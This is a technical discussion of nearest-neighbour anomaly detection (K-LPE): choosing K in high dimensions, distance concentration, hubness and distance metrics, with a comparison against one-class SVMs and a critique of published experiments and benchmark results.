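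The best K falls as the dimension rises because, in high dimensions, a ball has to be very wide to contain even a few points. If points fill a unit cube evenly, a smaller cube holding 11 of 400 points has sides of length 0.17 in two dimensions, 0.70 in ten and 0.99 in 256. For a ten-dimensional Gaussian, a ball around the centre needs a radius of about 1.65 standard deviations to hold 5 of 400 points, and the density at its edge is a quarter of the density at its centre.

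Zhao and Saligrama give a much simpler rule, having found that K near n^(2/5) was generally effective and that the best K was "relatively independent of dimension d". Their exponent of 2/5 equals the density-estimation exponent, 4/(d+4), only when d = 6. For 400 points, their rule gives K = 11 in any dimension, which is about a fifth of the K suited to density estimation in two dimensions and ten times the K suited to it in 256.

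Their evidence for the rule is thin. They used K = 9 for both radar data (34 dimensions, 175 training points) and images of handwritten digits (256 dimensions, 400 training points), which is close to the 8 and 11 that the rule gives. But they varied K only on a two-dimensional data set, so they didn't test whether another K would have worked better on the digits.

The rule might still work in high dimensions because K-LPE needs only the order of the distances and because real data may have far fewer effective dimensions than coordinates.

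### Ranking is easier than estimating a density

The noise in a ranking does not depend on the dimension. Suppose that the density is twice as high at one point as at another and is nearly constant around each. In two dimensions, the K-th neighbour distance is 29% shorter at the denser point. In 256 dimensions, it is only 0.27% shorter, but the noise in each distance shrinks in the same proportion, from about 17% to 0.13% for K = 9. The probability of ranking the two points correctly is therefore the same in both cases:

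| K | Probability of the correct order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 9 | 92% |
| 36 | 99.8% |

Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, compare a sample point's K-th neighbour distance with the radius of the ball around that point that holds exactly K/n of the probability. They prove a bound on the largest difference over all sample points that does not contain the dimension d, except possibly through a constant that depends on the distribution. However, the bound is loose. With 2,000 points, K = 20 and 95% confidence, it allows the probability within the K-th neighbour distance to differ from its target of 0.01 by as much as 0.062.

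The theorem covers the noise but not blurring, where the ball's radius fails to reflect the density at the ball's centre. Blurring gets worse with dimension, but even a lot of it can leave the ranking correct if it affects all points similarly. For a round Gaussian, the exact radius increases with distance from the Gaussian's centre for any K, so even wide balls put the points in the right order.

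The order becomes less accurate when blurring affects points of equal density differently. For example, the edge effect described earlier makes points near a sharp edge look too isolated. In the unit cube, the share of the volume within 0.05 of a face is 19% in two dimensions, 65% in ten and practically 100% in 256, so edge effects are no longer rare in high dimensions.

Small clusters cause a similar problem. If 20 of 1,000 reference points form a separate nominal cluster, each has only 19 neighbours within it. With K = 20, the K-th neighbour of every point in the cluster lies in another cluster, and the detector treats the whole cluster as isolated. K should therefore be smaller than the size of the smallest nominal cluster the detector is meant to accept.

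### Data near a lower-dimensional surface

The coordinates of real data usually depend on one another. Neighbouring pixels have similar values, for example, so realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. The intrinsic dimension of the data is the number of directions in which they vary near a point. For data on a smooth surface, it is the dimension of the surface.

Neighbour distances themselves provide an estimate. If the data have intrinsic dimension d′, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows as r^(d′). A common maximum-likelihood estimate at a point x is

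d′ ≈ (K − 1) / Σ ln(R_K(x)/R_j(x)),

where R_j(x) is the distance to the j-th neighbour and the sum runs from j = 1 to K − 1. In high dimensions the distances are nearly equal, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, estimate the intrinsic dimension of 50 data sets. The estimate is 11.8 for a set of handwritten digits with 240 pixel values each, and 13.6 for the radar data that Zhao and Saligrama used, which have 34 coordinates. Other data sets are harder, such as gisette, which has 5,000 coordinates and an estimate of 149.

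With an intrinsic dimension of 11.8, the density-optimal K for 400 points rises from 1.1 to about 4.5, which is half the K = 9 that Zhao and Saligrama used for their own digits. Intrinsic dimension explains part of the gap between 1.1 and 9, and the tolerance of rankings may explain the rest.

A low-dimensional surface helps only if the data lie very close to it. If 400 points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 in a 256-dimensional space, each point's ninth neighbour is only about 0.08 away. But if measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 affects every coordinate, two points at the same place on the circle end up about 0.23 apart. The neighbour distances then depend mostly on the noise, which spans all 256 dimensions.

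### What the consistency proof requires of K

Zhao and Saligrama's proof uses K-th neighbour distances within two halves of the sample, each with m points. For an input η, they set

K = (1 − 2m^(−1/6)) · m^(2/5) · (f0(η) − Δ),

where Δ bounds the blurring. The exponent 2/5 is the same as in their rule of thumb, but this K also depends on the unknown density at the input. In the worked example of a Gaussian in the unit square, with m = 1,000 and Δ left out, the formula gives K = 93 at the centre and K = 4.7 on the boundary of the minimum-volume set for α = 0.05. For m = 64 or less, it gives zero or a negative number.

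The dependence on the density looks like a side effect of the proof, which compares neighbour counts within the same radius of every input. If the radius varied with the input, the proof should work with one K for all inputs, as long as K grows with m but more slowly than m.

Root and colleagues multiply the formula for K by the volume of a ball of radius 1. This volume is 3.14 in two dimensions but 0.026 in 20. In 20 dimensions, where the density is 1, K therefore stays below 1 until each half has about 29,000 points. In 30 dimensions, each half needs about 5 × 10¹¹ points. The 2009 formula doesn't have this factor because the radius of its ball grows with √d, which offsets most of the fall in volume.

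In the 2009 proof, the blurring term Δ shrinks as m^(−6/(5d)). Halving it takes 2^(5d/6) times as much data:

| Dimensions | Increase in data needed to halve Δ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 times |
| 6 | 32 times |
| 30 | 34 million times |

The constant in front of this rate is also wrong. Zhao and Saligrama's Δ is

λ · m^(−6/(5d)) / (2πe(d + 2)),

where λ limits the curvature of the density. This suggests that, for a given λ and m^(−6/(5d)), the blurring gets smaller as dimensions are added. The error is in their Taylor expansion, which needs the average squared distance from the centre of a ball of radius ε to the points inside it. This average is dε²/(d + 2), but they use a value smaller by a factor of d². With the correct average, the bound becomes

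λ · d² · m^(−6/(5d)) / (4πe(d + 2)),

which grows roughly in proportion to d. In 20 dimensions, it is 200 times the printed value. The score still converges, because the constant doesn't affect the limit, but the corrected bound removes any suggestion that extra dimensions make blurring less serious.

Root and colleagues use the correct average, but they also add a term for the slope of the density, proportional to the radius rather than its square. In a ball that lies entirely inside the support, this term cancels, as in the 2009 proof, so it is unnecessary. Including it makes their bound shrink only as m^(−3/(5d)), so halving the bound in six dimensions takes 1,024 times as much data.

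### Distance concentration

In high dimensions, the distances between independent points vary little relative to their average. Two random points in the unit square are on average 0.52 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the 256-dimensional unit cube, the average is about 6.5, but the standard deviation is only 0.24. From a typical point in that cube, the nearest of 400 others is about 5.9 away and the farthest about 7.2.

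Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999) that, as dimension increases, the distance to the nearest point approaches the distance to the farthest under broad conditions that do not require independent coordinates. In experiments on real and synthetic data, the effect could appear with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

Concentration is a serious problem for ε-LPE, the variant that counts neighbours within a fixed radius. In the 256-dimensional example, almost every point would have no neighbours at a radius of 5 and would have all the other points as neighbours at a radius of 8. K-LPE avoids this because it adjusts the radius to each point.

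For K-LPE, the effect depends on how many coordinates carry the anomaly. Suppose that the nominal distribution is a standard Gaussian, and compare two kinds of anomaly. One has a single coordinate at 5, five standard deviations from the mean, and typical values elsewhere. The other is a nominal point with 0.5 added to every coordinate. Their exact p-values, for typical examples, are:

| Anomaly | p-value in 2 dimensions | p-value in 256 dimensions |
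|---|---|---|
| One coordinate at 5 | 0.000002 | 0.145 |
| Every coordinate shifted by 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.004 |

Extra dimensions make the widespread shift easier to detect because many small differences add up. They make the single extreme value harder to detect because ordinary variation in the other 255 coordinates has a similar effect on the density. A better density estimate would not help detect the extreme value, since these p-values already come from the ideal detector. The user would have to test coordinates separately or remove the irrelevant ones.

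Distances can also stay informative when the data form clusters. Take two Gaussian clusters in 256 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate and with centres 30 apart. Points in the same cluster are about 22.6 apart and points in different clusters about 37.6, with a standard deviation of roughly 1 in each case. Distances concentrate within each group of pairs, but the two groups do not overlap, so a point's nearest neighbours still reliably belong to its own cluster.

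### Hubness

Hubs are points that appear among the K nearest neighbours of unusually many other points. Antihubs appear among the K nearest neighbours of no other points, or almost none. Radovanović and colleagues showed that high dimensions produce both.

They drew 10,000 points with independent coordinates and counted how often each point was among the five nearest neighbours of another. The average count is always five, so they used skewness to measure how lopsided the counts were. Skewness is zero for a symmetrical distribution and rises when a few points have very high counts.

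| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform data | Skewness, Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

*GICDM* (2026), a paper about evaluating generative models, uses two other measures: the average count among the 1% of points with the highest counts, and the share of points that are not a neighbour of any other point. It reports that both increase with dimension for Gaussian data.

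Hubs form near the centre of the data. In a 256-dimensional standard Gaussian, nominal points are about 16 from the centre but about 22.6 from each other, and even the nearest of 1,000 other points is typically about 20 away. A reference point at the centre would therefore be the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. With K = 1, the scores of those points would depend only on their distance from the centre.

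Hubness depends more on intrinsic dimension than on the number of coordinates. Across their 50 real data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between skewness and intrinsic dimension, compared with 0.62 for the number of coordinates. They also shuffled the values within each coordinate, which keeps each coordinate's distribution but destroys the dependence between coordinates. On a set of spoken letters with 617 coordinates, this raised the skewness from 1.1 to 6.5.

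Some outlier detectors score a point by how often it is among other points' nearest neighbours. *CFOF* (2019) explains that hubness ruins these scores because most points become antihubs and receive the same extreme score. K-LPE doesn't use these counts. It instead uses the point's own nearest neighbours, and every point has exactly K of them.

Distance concentration still affects K-LPE indirectly. A point's mean squared distance to the nominal distribution equals its squared distance from the distribution's mean plus a constant. When distances concentrate, the K-th neighbour distance largely follows this average, so the score measures distance from the centre, or from the centre of the nearest cluster. This gives the correct density order for a round Gaussian, but for a more complicated shape the score can fail to reflect the structure that a nearest-neighbour method is supposed to detect.

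Radovanović and colleagues describe hubs as lying in low-density regions, which conflicts with the meaning of density used for minimum-volume sets. The density of a Gaussian is highest at its centre, where the p-value is 1, but in high dimensions the probability of finding a point near the centre is low because that region has very little volume.

*scikit-hubness* (2019) describes free software that measures hubness and reduces it with several methods. A user who changes the distances this way should do so before calibration and treat reference points, calibration points and inputs identically.

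### Tests of K and of averaged distances

Root and colleagues tested several values of K for the averaged-distance score. Their nominal distribution was a mixture of two elongated Gaussians in the plane, and the anomalies were uniform over a surrounding square. They used 600 training points, with 500 nominal and 1,000 anomalous test points, and averaged the results over five runs:

| K | AUROC |
|---|---|
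| 5 | 0.919 |
| 10 | 0.925 |
| 20 | 0.924 |
| 40 | 0.923 |
| Ideal detector | 0.929 |

An eightfold change in K moved the AUROC by only 0.006. The example has two dimensions, a smooth density and the kind of anomaly the theory assumes, so it is not evidence about high dimensions. The density-optimal K is about 71 here, ignoring the constant, so even K = 40 was too small to test the effect of too much blurring.

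Gu and colleagues provide evidence on data with many more coordinates. They set K to 3% of the sample and compared the K-th neighbour distance with the averaged distance. They also tested the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Their samples contained unlabelled anomalies, unlike the clean reference set that K-LPE assumes. The table gives the AUROC on six data sets:

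| Data set | Coordinates | K-th distance | Averaged distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gisette | 4,970 | 0.543 | 0.570 | 0.675 |
| Isolet | 617 | 0.648 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Letter | 617 | 0.683 | 0.716 | 0.785 |
| Madelon | 500 | 0.555 | 0.561 | 0.545 |
| Ionosphere | 33 | 0.980 | 0.983 | 0.945 |
| Cancer | 30 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.810 |

The averaged distance did better than the K-th distance on all six data sets, but the gains are small compared with the differences between them. Those differences depend on how far the anomalies lie from the nominal data as well as on intrinsic dimension. Radovanović and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension at about 14 for both the spoken letters in isolet and the ionosphere data, yet the averaged distance has an AUROC of 0.68 on one and 0.98 on the other.

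LOF was clearly better on the three data sets at the top of the table. This suggests that using a single distance scale for the whole data set can hurt detection when the nominal density varies. But LOF was worse on ionosphere and much worse on cancer, so local rescaling isn't a safe default.

The advantage of averaging also disappears on other data. The K-th distance had the higher AUROC on 14 of 23 further data sets and the averaged distance on the other 9, but Gu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. On one set of digits, the K-th distance had an AUROC of 0.84 and the averaged distance 0.54. Tight groups of anomalies in the sample would produce such a gap. Suppose 20 anomalies nearly coincide, 10 units from all nominal points, and K = 25. The K-th distance from each anomaly is 10, but the averaged distance is only 2.4 because 19 of the 25 neighbours are other anomalies.

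Gu and colleagues' theory for contaminated samples requires K/n to exceed the share of anomalies, so that an anomaly's K neighbours cannot all be other anomalies. This sets a lower limit on K when the reference set may be contaminated, while the smallest nominal group sets an upper limit. If a contaminating group is as large as a real nominal group, no K can reliably accept the nominal group and flag the contaminating one, so someone has to look at the points and decide which group is nominal.

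### Choosing the distance

Euclidean distance gives equal weight to a unit difference in every coordinate. Zhao and Saligrama therefore rescaled each coordinate of their high-dimensional data to run from 0 to 1, which stops coordinates with large numerical ranges from dominating. This scaling depends on the most extreme training values, so one faulty measurement can squeeze the rest of that coordinate's values into a narrow range. Dividing by the standard deviation instead reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

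They then used geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path along the surface on which the data lie. The usual way to estimate it is to link each point to its nearest neighbours and add up the lengths of the links along the shortest route. Two points on neighbouring turns of a spiral may be close in Euclidean distance but far apart along the spiral.

For K-LPE, geodesic and Euclidean distance often give the same score. If the graph links every point to at least its K nearest neighbours, the graph distance to each of those neighbours is the Euclidean distance, and no route to any other point can be shorter than the straight line to it. The K-th neighbour distance is therefore the same under both distances. Geodesic distance changes the score only if K is larger than the number of links per point. When K is small, Euclidean distance already adapts to a smooth surface, because the nearest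 neighbours lie along the surface.

Mahalanobis distance takes account of scale and correlation. With S as the covariance matrix of the nominal data, it is

√((x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y)).

The Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance after a linear transformation that gives the data a variance of 1 in every direction. Like any linear change of coordinates, this transformation leaves the exact p-value unchanged but can greatly change the nearest-neighbour score.

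Euclidean distance can miss an anomaly in low-variance coordinates. For example, the reference points might come from a 256-dimensional Gaussian in which half of the coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half 0.1, and an anomalous input from the same Gaussian with the 0.1 doubled to 0.2. The input's exact p-value is practically zero, but with 1,000 reference points and Euclidean distance, its typical K-LPE score is about 0.4, because ordinary variation in the high-variance coordinates is much larger than the change. Mahalanobis distance puts both halves on the same scale, which makes the anomaly obvious.

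The same rescaling does harm when the directions with little variance contain only measurement noise. For the noisy circle in 256 dimensions, it would enlarge the noise until every direction had the same variance, removing the advantage of the low intrinsic dimension. The covariance estimate S is also unreliable unless there are many more points than coordinates, and it has no inverse when there are fewer points than coordinates. Adding a small constant to its diagonal makes it invertible and limits how much the transformation enlarges the noise.

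Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors scaled to length 1, it equals half the squared Euclidean distance, so both rank neighbours in the same order. Cosine distance suits data where vector length is irrelevant, such as word counts from documents of different lengths. It cannot detect an anomaly that differs from nominal inputs only in vector length.

Cosine distance avoids hubs for Gaussian data centred on the origin, but not in general. Radovanović and colleagues measured a skewness of 8.8 using cosine distance on film reviews with 11,885 coordinates. They also found hubs with a fractional distance that other researchers had proposed for high-dimensional data.

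### Choosing K without labelled anomalies

The published rules for K differ widely for large samples. Qian and colleagues state their consistency theorem for the averaged distance with K of order n^(1/2), but use K = 20 with 2,000 training points, which is closer to n^(2/5). The table compares the rules, ignoring constants:

| Reference points | n^(2/5) | n^(1/2) | 3% of n | n^(4/(d+4)), d = 2 | n^(4/(d+4)), d = 10 |
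|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 11 | 20 | 12 | 54 | 5.5 |
| 2,000 | 21 | 45 | 60 | 159 | 8.8 |
| 50,000 | 76 | 224 | 1,500 | 1,357 | 22 |

If K is a fixed percentage of n, the ball always holds the same share of the probability, so it doesn't shrink as the sample grows and the blurring never disappears.

Nominal data alone can't show which K has the most power. After calibration, every K has the same expected false-alarm rate, so a good false-alarm rate on nominal test data is no evidence for a particular K.

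One possible criterion, from the definition of the minimum-volume set, is to choose the K that gives the smallest accepted region at the chosen false-alarm rate. To compare the regions, the user can calibrate the detector for each K, generate random points uniformly over the input space and count how many it accepts. This works well in a few dimensions. In hundreds of dimensions, uniform random points look nothing like the data. Random pixel values, for example, produce images of static. The detector rejects practically all such points for every K, so the counts are little help in choosing K.

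A more realistic test treats one known kind of nominal input as anomalous. With ten kinds, the user can build the reference set from nine, measure how well each K detects the tenth, and repeat this until each kind has been left out once. The chosen K then suits anomalies that resemble a missing kind of nominal input, but may not suit others. These trials need data separate from the final calibration set.

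Where no such groups exist, a reasonable starting point is K near n^(2/5), adjusted to stay larger than any suspected cluster of contaminating points and smaller than the smallest nominal group. The user can then compare the inputs flagged using K/2 with those flagged using 2K. If the lists are nearly the same, the exact choice of K matters little for those inputs. If they differ, a person can examine the inputs that appear on only one list, because whether they are flagged depends on K.

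## Comparison with one-class support vector machines

Zhao and Saligrama compare K-LPE with the one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM), which also learns from nominal data alone. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, by Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, describes the method (technical report 1999, journal version 2001). They wanted to find a simple region that a new nominal input falls outside with probability at most ν, a value between 0 and 1 chosen in advance by the user. K-LPE scores an input by its distance to one neighbour, while the SVM gives every training point a weight and adds up the input's weighted similarities to all of them.

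### How the SVM draws its boundary

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/c),

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth c sets how quickly it falls. A kernel is also the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(y), where Φ is a map into a space with many more dimensions. The SVM works in that space but only ever computes k.

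Because k(x, x) = 1, the Gaussian kernel places every mapped point on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin. The SVM looks for a flat surface, or hyperplane, that cuts off a cap of the sphere containing most of the training points and lies as far from the origin as possible. For n training points, it solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξ_i − ρ subject to w·Φ(x_i) ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

The vector w gives the direction of the hyperplane, and ρ is its offset from the origin. The slack ξ_i measures how far a training point falls short of the hyperplane. Weinstein (2009), in *Support Vector Novelty Detection*, reproduces the paper's derivation, which turns this into a problem about one weight a_i for each training point:

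minimise ½ Σ a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j) subject to 0 ≤ a_i ≤ 1/(νn) and Σ a_i = 1.

The detector accepts an input x when h(x) = Σ a_i k(x_i, x) is at least ρ. The optimisation also determines ρ, because any training point x_i whose weight a_i is strictly between 0 and the upper limit lies on the boundary, where h(x_i) = ρ.

The parameter ν is an upper limit on the share of training points outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share that are support vectors (points with non-zero weight). Both limits hold because the weights add up to 1 and none can exceed 1/(νn). Every training point outside the boundary has this maximum weight, so at most νn points can lie outside. At least νn points must have non-zero weight for the total to reach 1.

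The earlier example, with training points at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, is small enough to solve exactly. The table gives the solution for three bandwidths. At each bandwidth, the solution is the same for every ν up to 0.4.

| Bandwidth c | Support vectors | Threshold ρ | h(5) | h(7) | h(12) | Inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | all five | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 5, 7 and 12 |
| 8 | 1, 4 and 8 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 5 and 12 |
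| 32 | 1 and 8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 12 |

No training point lies outside the boundary in any of the three fits, but each fit makes different decisions. The share of training points outside the boundary is therefore a poor guide to the false-alarm rate on new inputs. With c = 2, the SVM accepts only inputs very close to a training point and would flag many nominal inputs, even if the user had set ν to 0.05.

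With the two narrower kernels, the SVM also ranks the input at 7 as more typical than the one at 5. K-LPE ranks them the other way, with scores of 0.2 at 7 and 0.6 at 5. The SVM's order comes from the isolated training point at 8. That point has no close neighbours to raise h there, so it needs the largest weight to reach the boundary, which also raises h at 7.

### Support vector data description

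Tax and Duin's support vector data description, from 1999, encloses the mapped points in a ball instead of cutting them off with a hyperplane. It looks for the centre z and radius R that solve

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξ_i subject to ‖Φ(x_i) − z‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

With a Gaussian kernel, the ball and hyperplane methods make identical decisions, because all the mapped points lie on one sphere and a ball and a hyperplane cut the same kind of cap from it. The same holds for any kernel that depends only on the difference x − y, since k(x, x) is then constant. With other kernels the methods can differ. For example, with the ordinary inner product x·y, the ball method accepts points inside a ball in the original space, while the hyperplane method accepts all points on one side of a flat boundary.

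### What the fitted function estimates

When ν = 1, every weight must equal 1/n. With a Gaussian kernel, h is then proportional to a kernel density estimate (or Parzen estimate), which places a bump of fixed width on every training point and averages the bumps. For smaller ν, the SVM builds a similar function from only some of the training points.

The fixed width is the main difference from K-LPE, whose balls grow where points are sparse. Suppose that half of the nominal inputs come from a Gaussian at 0 with standard deviation 0.1, and half from a Gaussian at 10 with standard deviation 1. An input at 0.5 is five standard deviations from the narrow cluster's centre, and its exact p-value is about 0.000003. Bumps with a standard deviation of 1 (c = 2) spread the narrow cluster so widely that the p-value computed from the kernel estimate is 0.5, however many training points there are. Bumps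 with a standard deviation of 0.1 avoid this but are too narrow for the wide cluster. With 100 training points, only about one lies within 0.2 of 12, which is two standard deviations from the wide cluster's centre, so the estimate there is mostly noise.

The one-class SVM can still recover density level sets in the limit of large samples. Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, prove this for an equivalent formulation, in which the fitted function f minimises

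(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − f(x_i)) + λ‖f‖².

The SVM's boundary is now the set where f = 1, and λ takes the place of ν. Vert and Vert keep λ fixed while the sample grows and the bandwidth shrinks at a suitable rate. They show that f converges to f0(x)/(2λ) wherever the density f0 is at most 2λ, and to 1 elsewhere.

The reason is that, as the bandwidth shrinks, ‖f‖² approaches the integral of f(x)². The problem then splits into a separate one at each point x, which is to choose the value v that minimises

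f0(x) · max(0, 1 − v) + λv².

Setting the derivative to zero gives v = f0(x)/(2λ). If this value is above 1, the best v is 1, because raising v past 1 only increases the penalty.

The user can therefore obtain every level set with a density level below 2λ from one fit by lowering the threshold on f. Root and colleagues claim instead that a one-class SVM approximates a single level set and that other thresholds only give scaled copies of it. The contours they show in support come from RankAD trained on two levels, not from a one-class SVM. They may be right about wide kernels, since the theorem only covers the limit of narrow kernels.

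The theorem also gives a reason not to use the SVM's own boundary. The result on level sets requires a level strictly below 2λ, but the boundary f = 1 corresponds to 2λ. The limiting function equals 1 throughout the denser region, so in a finite sample small errors can push its value below 1 for ordinary inputs. The fit with c = 2 in the hand example has this problem.

In the same limit, the share of nominal probability below the level 2λ is smaller than ν. Since the weights average 1/n and cannot exceed 1/(νn), ν is the ratio of the average weight to the largest one. Points below the level have the largest weight. In the denser region, f is flat, so the weights there must be inversely proportional to the density. Averaging over the nominal distribution gives

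ν = P0(x : f0(x) < 2λ) + 2λ · V,

where V is the volume of the region in which the density is at least 2λ. For the Gaussian in the unit square, the minimum-volume set at α = 0.05 has a density of 0.80 at its boundary and an area of 0.188, so the matching ν is 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.188, or 0.20. If the user set ν to 0.05, only about 0.9% of the nominal probability would lie below 2λ. A better approach is to choose ν well above the intended false-alarm rate and then lower the threshold on f using held-out nominal data.

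Vert and Vert assume less about the density than K-LPE's consistency theorem does. The density must be bounded and confined to a bounded region, but it may have plateaus, sharp edges and places where it falls gradually to zero. Their guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it concerns the excess mass of the estimated set, which is the set's probability minus the density level times its volume. It therefore doesn't ensure the right decision for each individual input.

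One-class support vector machines also converge more slowly in high dimensions. For densities of moderate regularity, Vert and Vert's bound on the integrated squared error of f shrinks at nearly the rate n^(−2/(3d+4)). Halving the bound takes about 32 times as much data in two dimensions and about 130,000 times as much in ten.

### Tuning and computing costs

| | K-LPE | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|
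| Settings | K and a distance | kernel, bandwidth c and ν |
| Level sets from one fit | all | in the limit, those with a density level below 2λ |
| Preparation | n²d | a quadratic program, of order n³ with a standard solver |
| Each input | nd | sd, for s support vectors |

Zhao and Saligrama object that the user has no natural way to choose the SVM's bandwidth, c, without labelled anomalies. The same is true of the number of neighbours, K, in the nearest-neighbour score. For c, the user can at least set ν = 1, which makes the SVM a kernel density estimate, and keep the bandwidth that gives held-out nominal points the highest likelihood. This favours an accurate density estimate, which may not have the most power to detect anomalies.

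K is still easier to set than c because it is a whole number that does not depend on the units of measurement. Converting metres to millimetres, for example, multiplies the appropriate c by a million. A poor choice of c can also do more damage, as in the example with two clusters.

The SVM takes less time per input than K-LPE when it has few support vectors. But it has at least νn of them, so the large ν recommended above reduces this advantage. With 2,000 training points and ν = 0.5, the SVM has at least 1,000 support vectors and computes at least half as many distances as K-LPE. The SVM is also harder to train. But Platt and colleagues give an algorithm that adjusts two weights at a time, and according to the pages that Weinstein reproduces, it scales better in practice than a standard solver.

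### False-alarm control

Zhao and Saligrama also argue that an SVM's settings are difficult to relate to a desired false-alarm rate, and they are right about ν. The original paper proves a bound on the probability that a nominal input falls outside a slightly enlarged region, but one of the bound's terms has a factor of 16 × 103², or about 170,000. Weinstein calls the bound loose and not directly applicable in practice. However, it includes a term for training points beyond the threshold, which the similar bound for RankAD lacks.

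A separate calibration set removes the difficulty, because the conformal guarantee applies to h(x) as well as to neighbour distances. The user only has to count the calibration points whose h is no larger than the input's.

K-LPE still has an advantage when nominal data are scarce, because it can use every point both as a reference and for calibration. With 109 points, its corrected leave-one-out p-value can be as small as 1/110. Training an SVM on 70 of these points leaves 39 for calibration, so its p-value cannot be below 1/40. Ranking the input among the SVM's training points would not be valid, because the optimisation has fitted the boundary to them. In the hand example with c = 2, all five training points have the same value of h. A leave-one-out version would require refitting the SVM without each point in turn, and the earlier proof for neighbour distances does not cover it.

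### The 2009 experiments

Zhao and Saligrama tested their scores on four benchmark data sets. In each, they treated one class as nominal and the rest as anomalous.

| Data set | Dimensions | Score | Training points | Nominal test points | Anomalous test points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 2 | K-LPE, K from 2 to 12 | 109 | 108 | 183 |
| Wine | 13 | ε-LPE, ε = 0.9 | 39 | 20 | 158 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | K-LPE, K = 9 | 175 | 50 | 126 |
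| USPS digits | 256 | K-LPE, K = 9 | 400 | 367 | 33 |

K-LPE was compared with a one-class SVM only on Banana, an artificial data set with two curved classes. Varying ν at a fixed bandwidth gave an ROC curve for the SVM, and of the several bandwidths tried, the comparison used the one with the highest AUROC, c = 1.5. Choosing it with the test labels favoured the SVM, but K-LPE still had the better curve for all six values of K plotted.

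Zhao and Saligrama may have put the SVM at a disadvantage by the way they traced its curve. In the hand example, changing ν has no effect until it exceeds 0.4, so small values of ν cannot produce a low false-alarm rate. Fitting the SVM once with a large ν and then moving the threshold on h would avoid this, and the theory of Vert and Vert supports that approach. Zhao and Saligrama did not try it, so they showed only that K-LPE beat one way of using the SVM on one two-dimensional problem.

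K-LPE's false-alarm rates on Banana were close to their targets, at 0.06 for α = 0.05 and 0.09 for α = 0.08. With 108 nominal test points, these rates mean six or seven false alarms and ten false alarms, respectively. Six or seven alarms are compatible with a true rate between about 0.02 and 0.13, so the test could have detected only a false-alarm rate far above the target. The paper also gives inconsistent training-set sizes for Banana, with 109 points in the text and 400 in the caption of the ROC plot.

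The Gaussian-mixture experiment described earlier did not include the SVM, so its results don't show how the SVM performs. The experiment produced a near-optimal curve with 160 training points and a lower one with 40.

For Wine and Ionosphere, Zhao and Saligrama show only the ROC curves of their own scores. With 20 nominal test points, the Wine experiment can measure the false-alarm rate only in steps of 5%. Its count of 158 anomalies looks wrong. The Wine collection has 178 samples, so only 119 should remain after subtracting the 39 nominal training and 20 nominal test points. The printed figure equals 119 plus the 39 training points.

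Zhao and Saligrama compare K-LPE with an SVM on the USPS images of handwritten digits, with 0 as the nominal class. They report a "false-positive" rate of 6.1% and a "false alarm rate" of 5.7% for K-LPE, compared with 7% and 9% for an SVM with ν = 5%. Earlier in the paper, they define the two terms as the same thing. Here the first figure is almost certainly the miss rate, because 2 of the 33 test anomalies is 6.1% and 21 of the 367 nominal test images is 5.7%. The paper also gives the threshold as α = 0.5, which must be a misprint for 0.05, since a threshold of 0.5 would flag about half of the nominal images.

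These figures don't show which method is better. Zhao and Saligrama took the SVM's numbers from the 2001 article instead of running the SVM on their own training and test images. Two misses out of 33 are compatible with a true miss rate between about 1% and 20%, so the difference between 6.1% and 7% is too small to show which method has the lower miss rate. K-LPE's lower false-alarm rate is not evidence of a better score either, because it partly depends on the threshold chosen for each method.

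### Eight larger data sets

Root and colleagues ran a larger comparison. They trained each detector on 2,000 nominal points from each of eight data sets, tested it on the anomalies and up to 80,000 of the remaining nominal points, and averaged the AUROC over five runs. The detectors included the averaged form of K-LPE, with K = 20, and Sricharan and Hero's bipartite method.

| Data set | Dimensions | One-class SVM | Averaged K-LPE | Bipartite | RankAD | Isolation forest |
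|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annthyroid | 6 | 0.681 | 0.753 | 0.823 | 0.844 | 0.856 |
| Forest Cover | 10 | 0.869 | 0.876 | 0.889 | 0.932 | 0.853 |
| HTTP | 3 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.986 |
| Mammography | 6 | 0.863 | 0.879 | 0.886 | 0.909 | 0.891 |
| Mulcross | 4 | 0.970 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.971 |
| Satellite | 36 | 0.774 | 0.884 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 0.812 |
| Shuttle | 9 | 0.975 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
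| SMTP | 3 | 0.751 | 0.900 | 0.902 | 0.934 | 0.869 |

Averaged K-LPE has a higher AUROC than the one-class SVM on all eight data sets, but the gap is below 0.03 on five, and most of its overall advantage comes from Annthyroid, Satellite and SMTP. RankAD does as well as averaged K-LPE or better on every data set. Root and colleagues describe RankAD's performance as superior on all the data sets, but the isolation forest beats it on Annthyroid.

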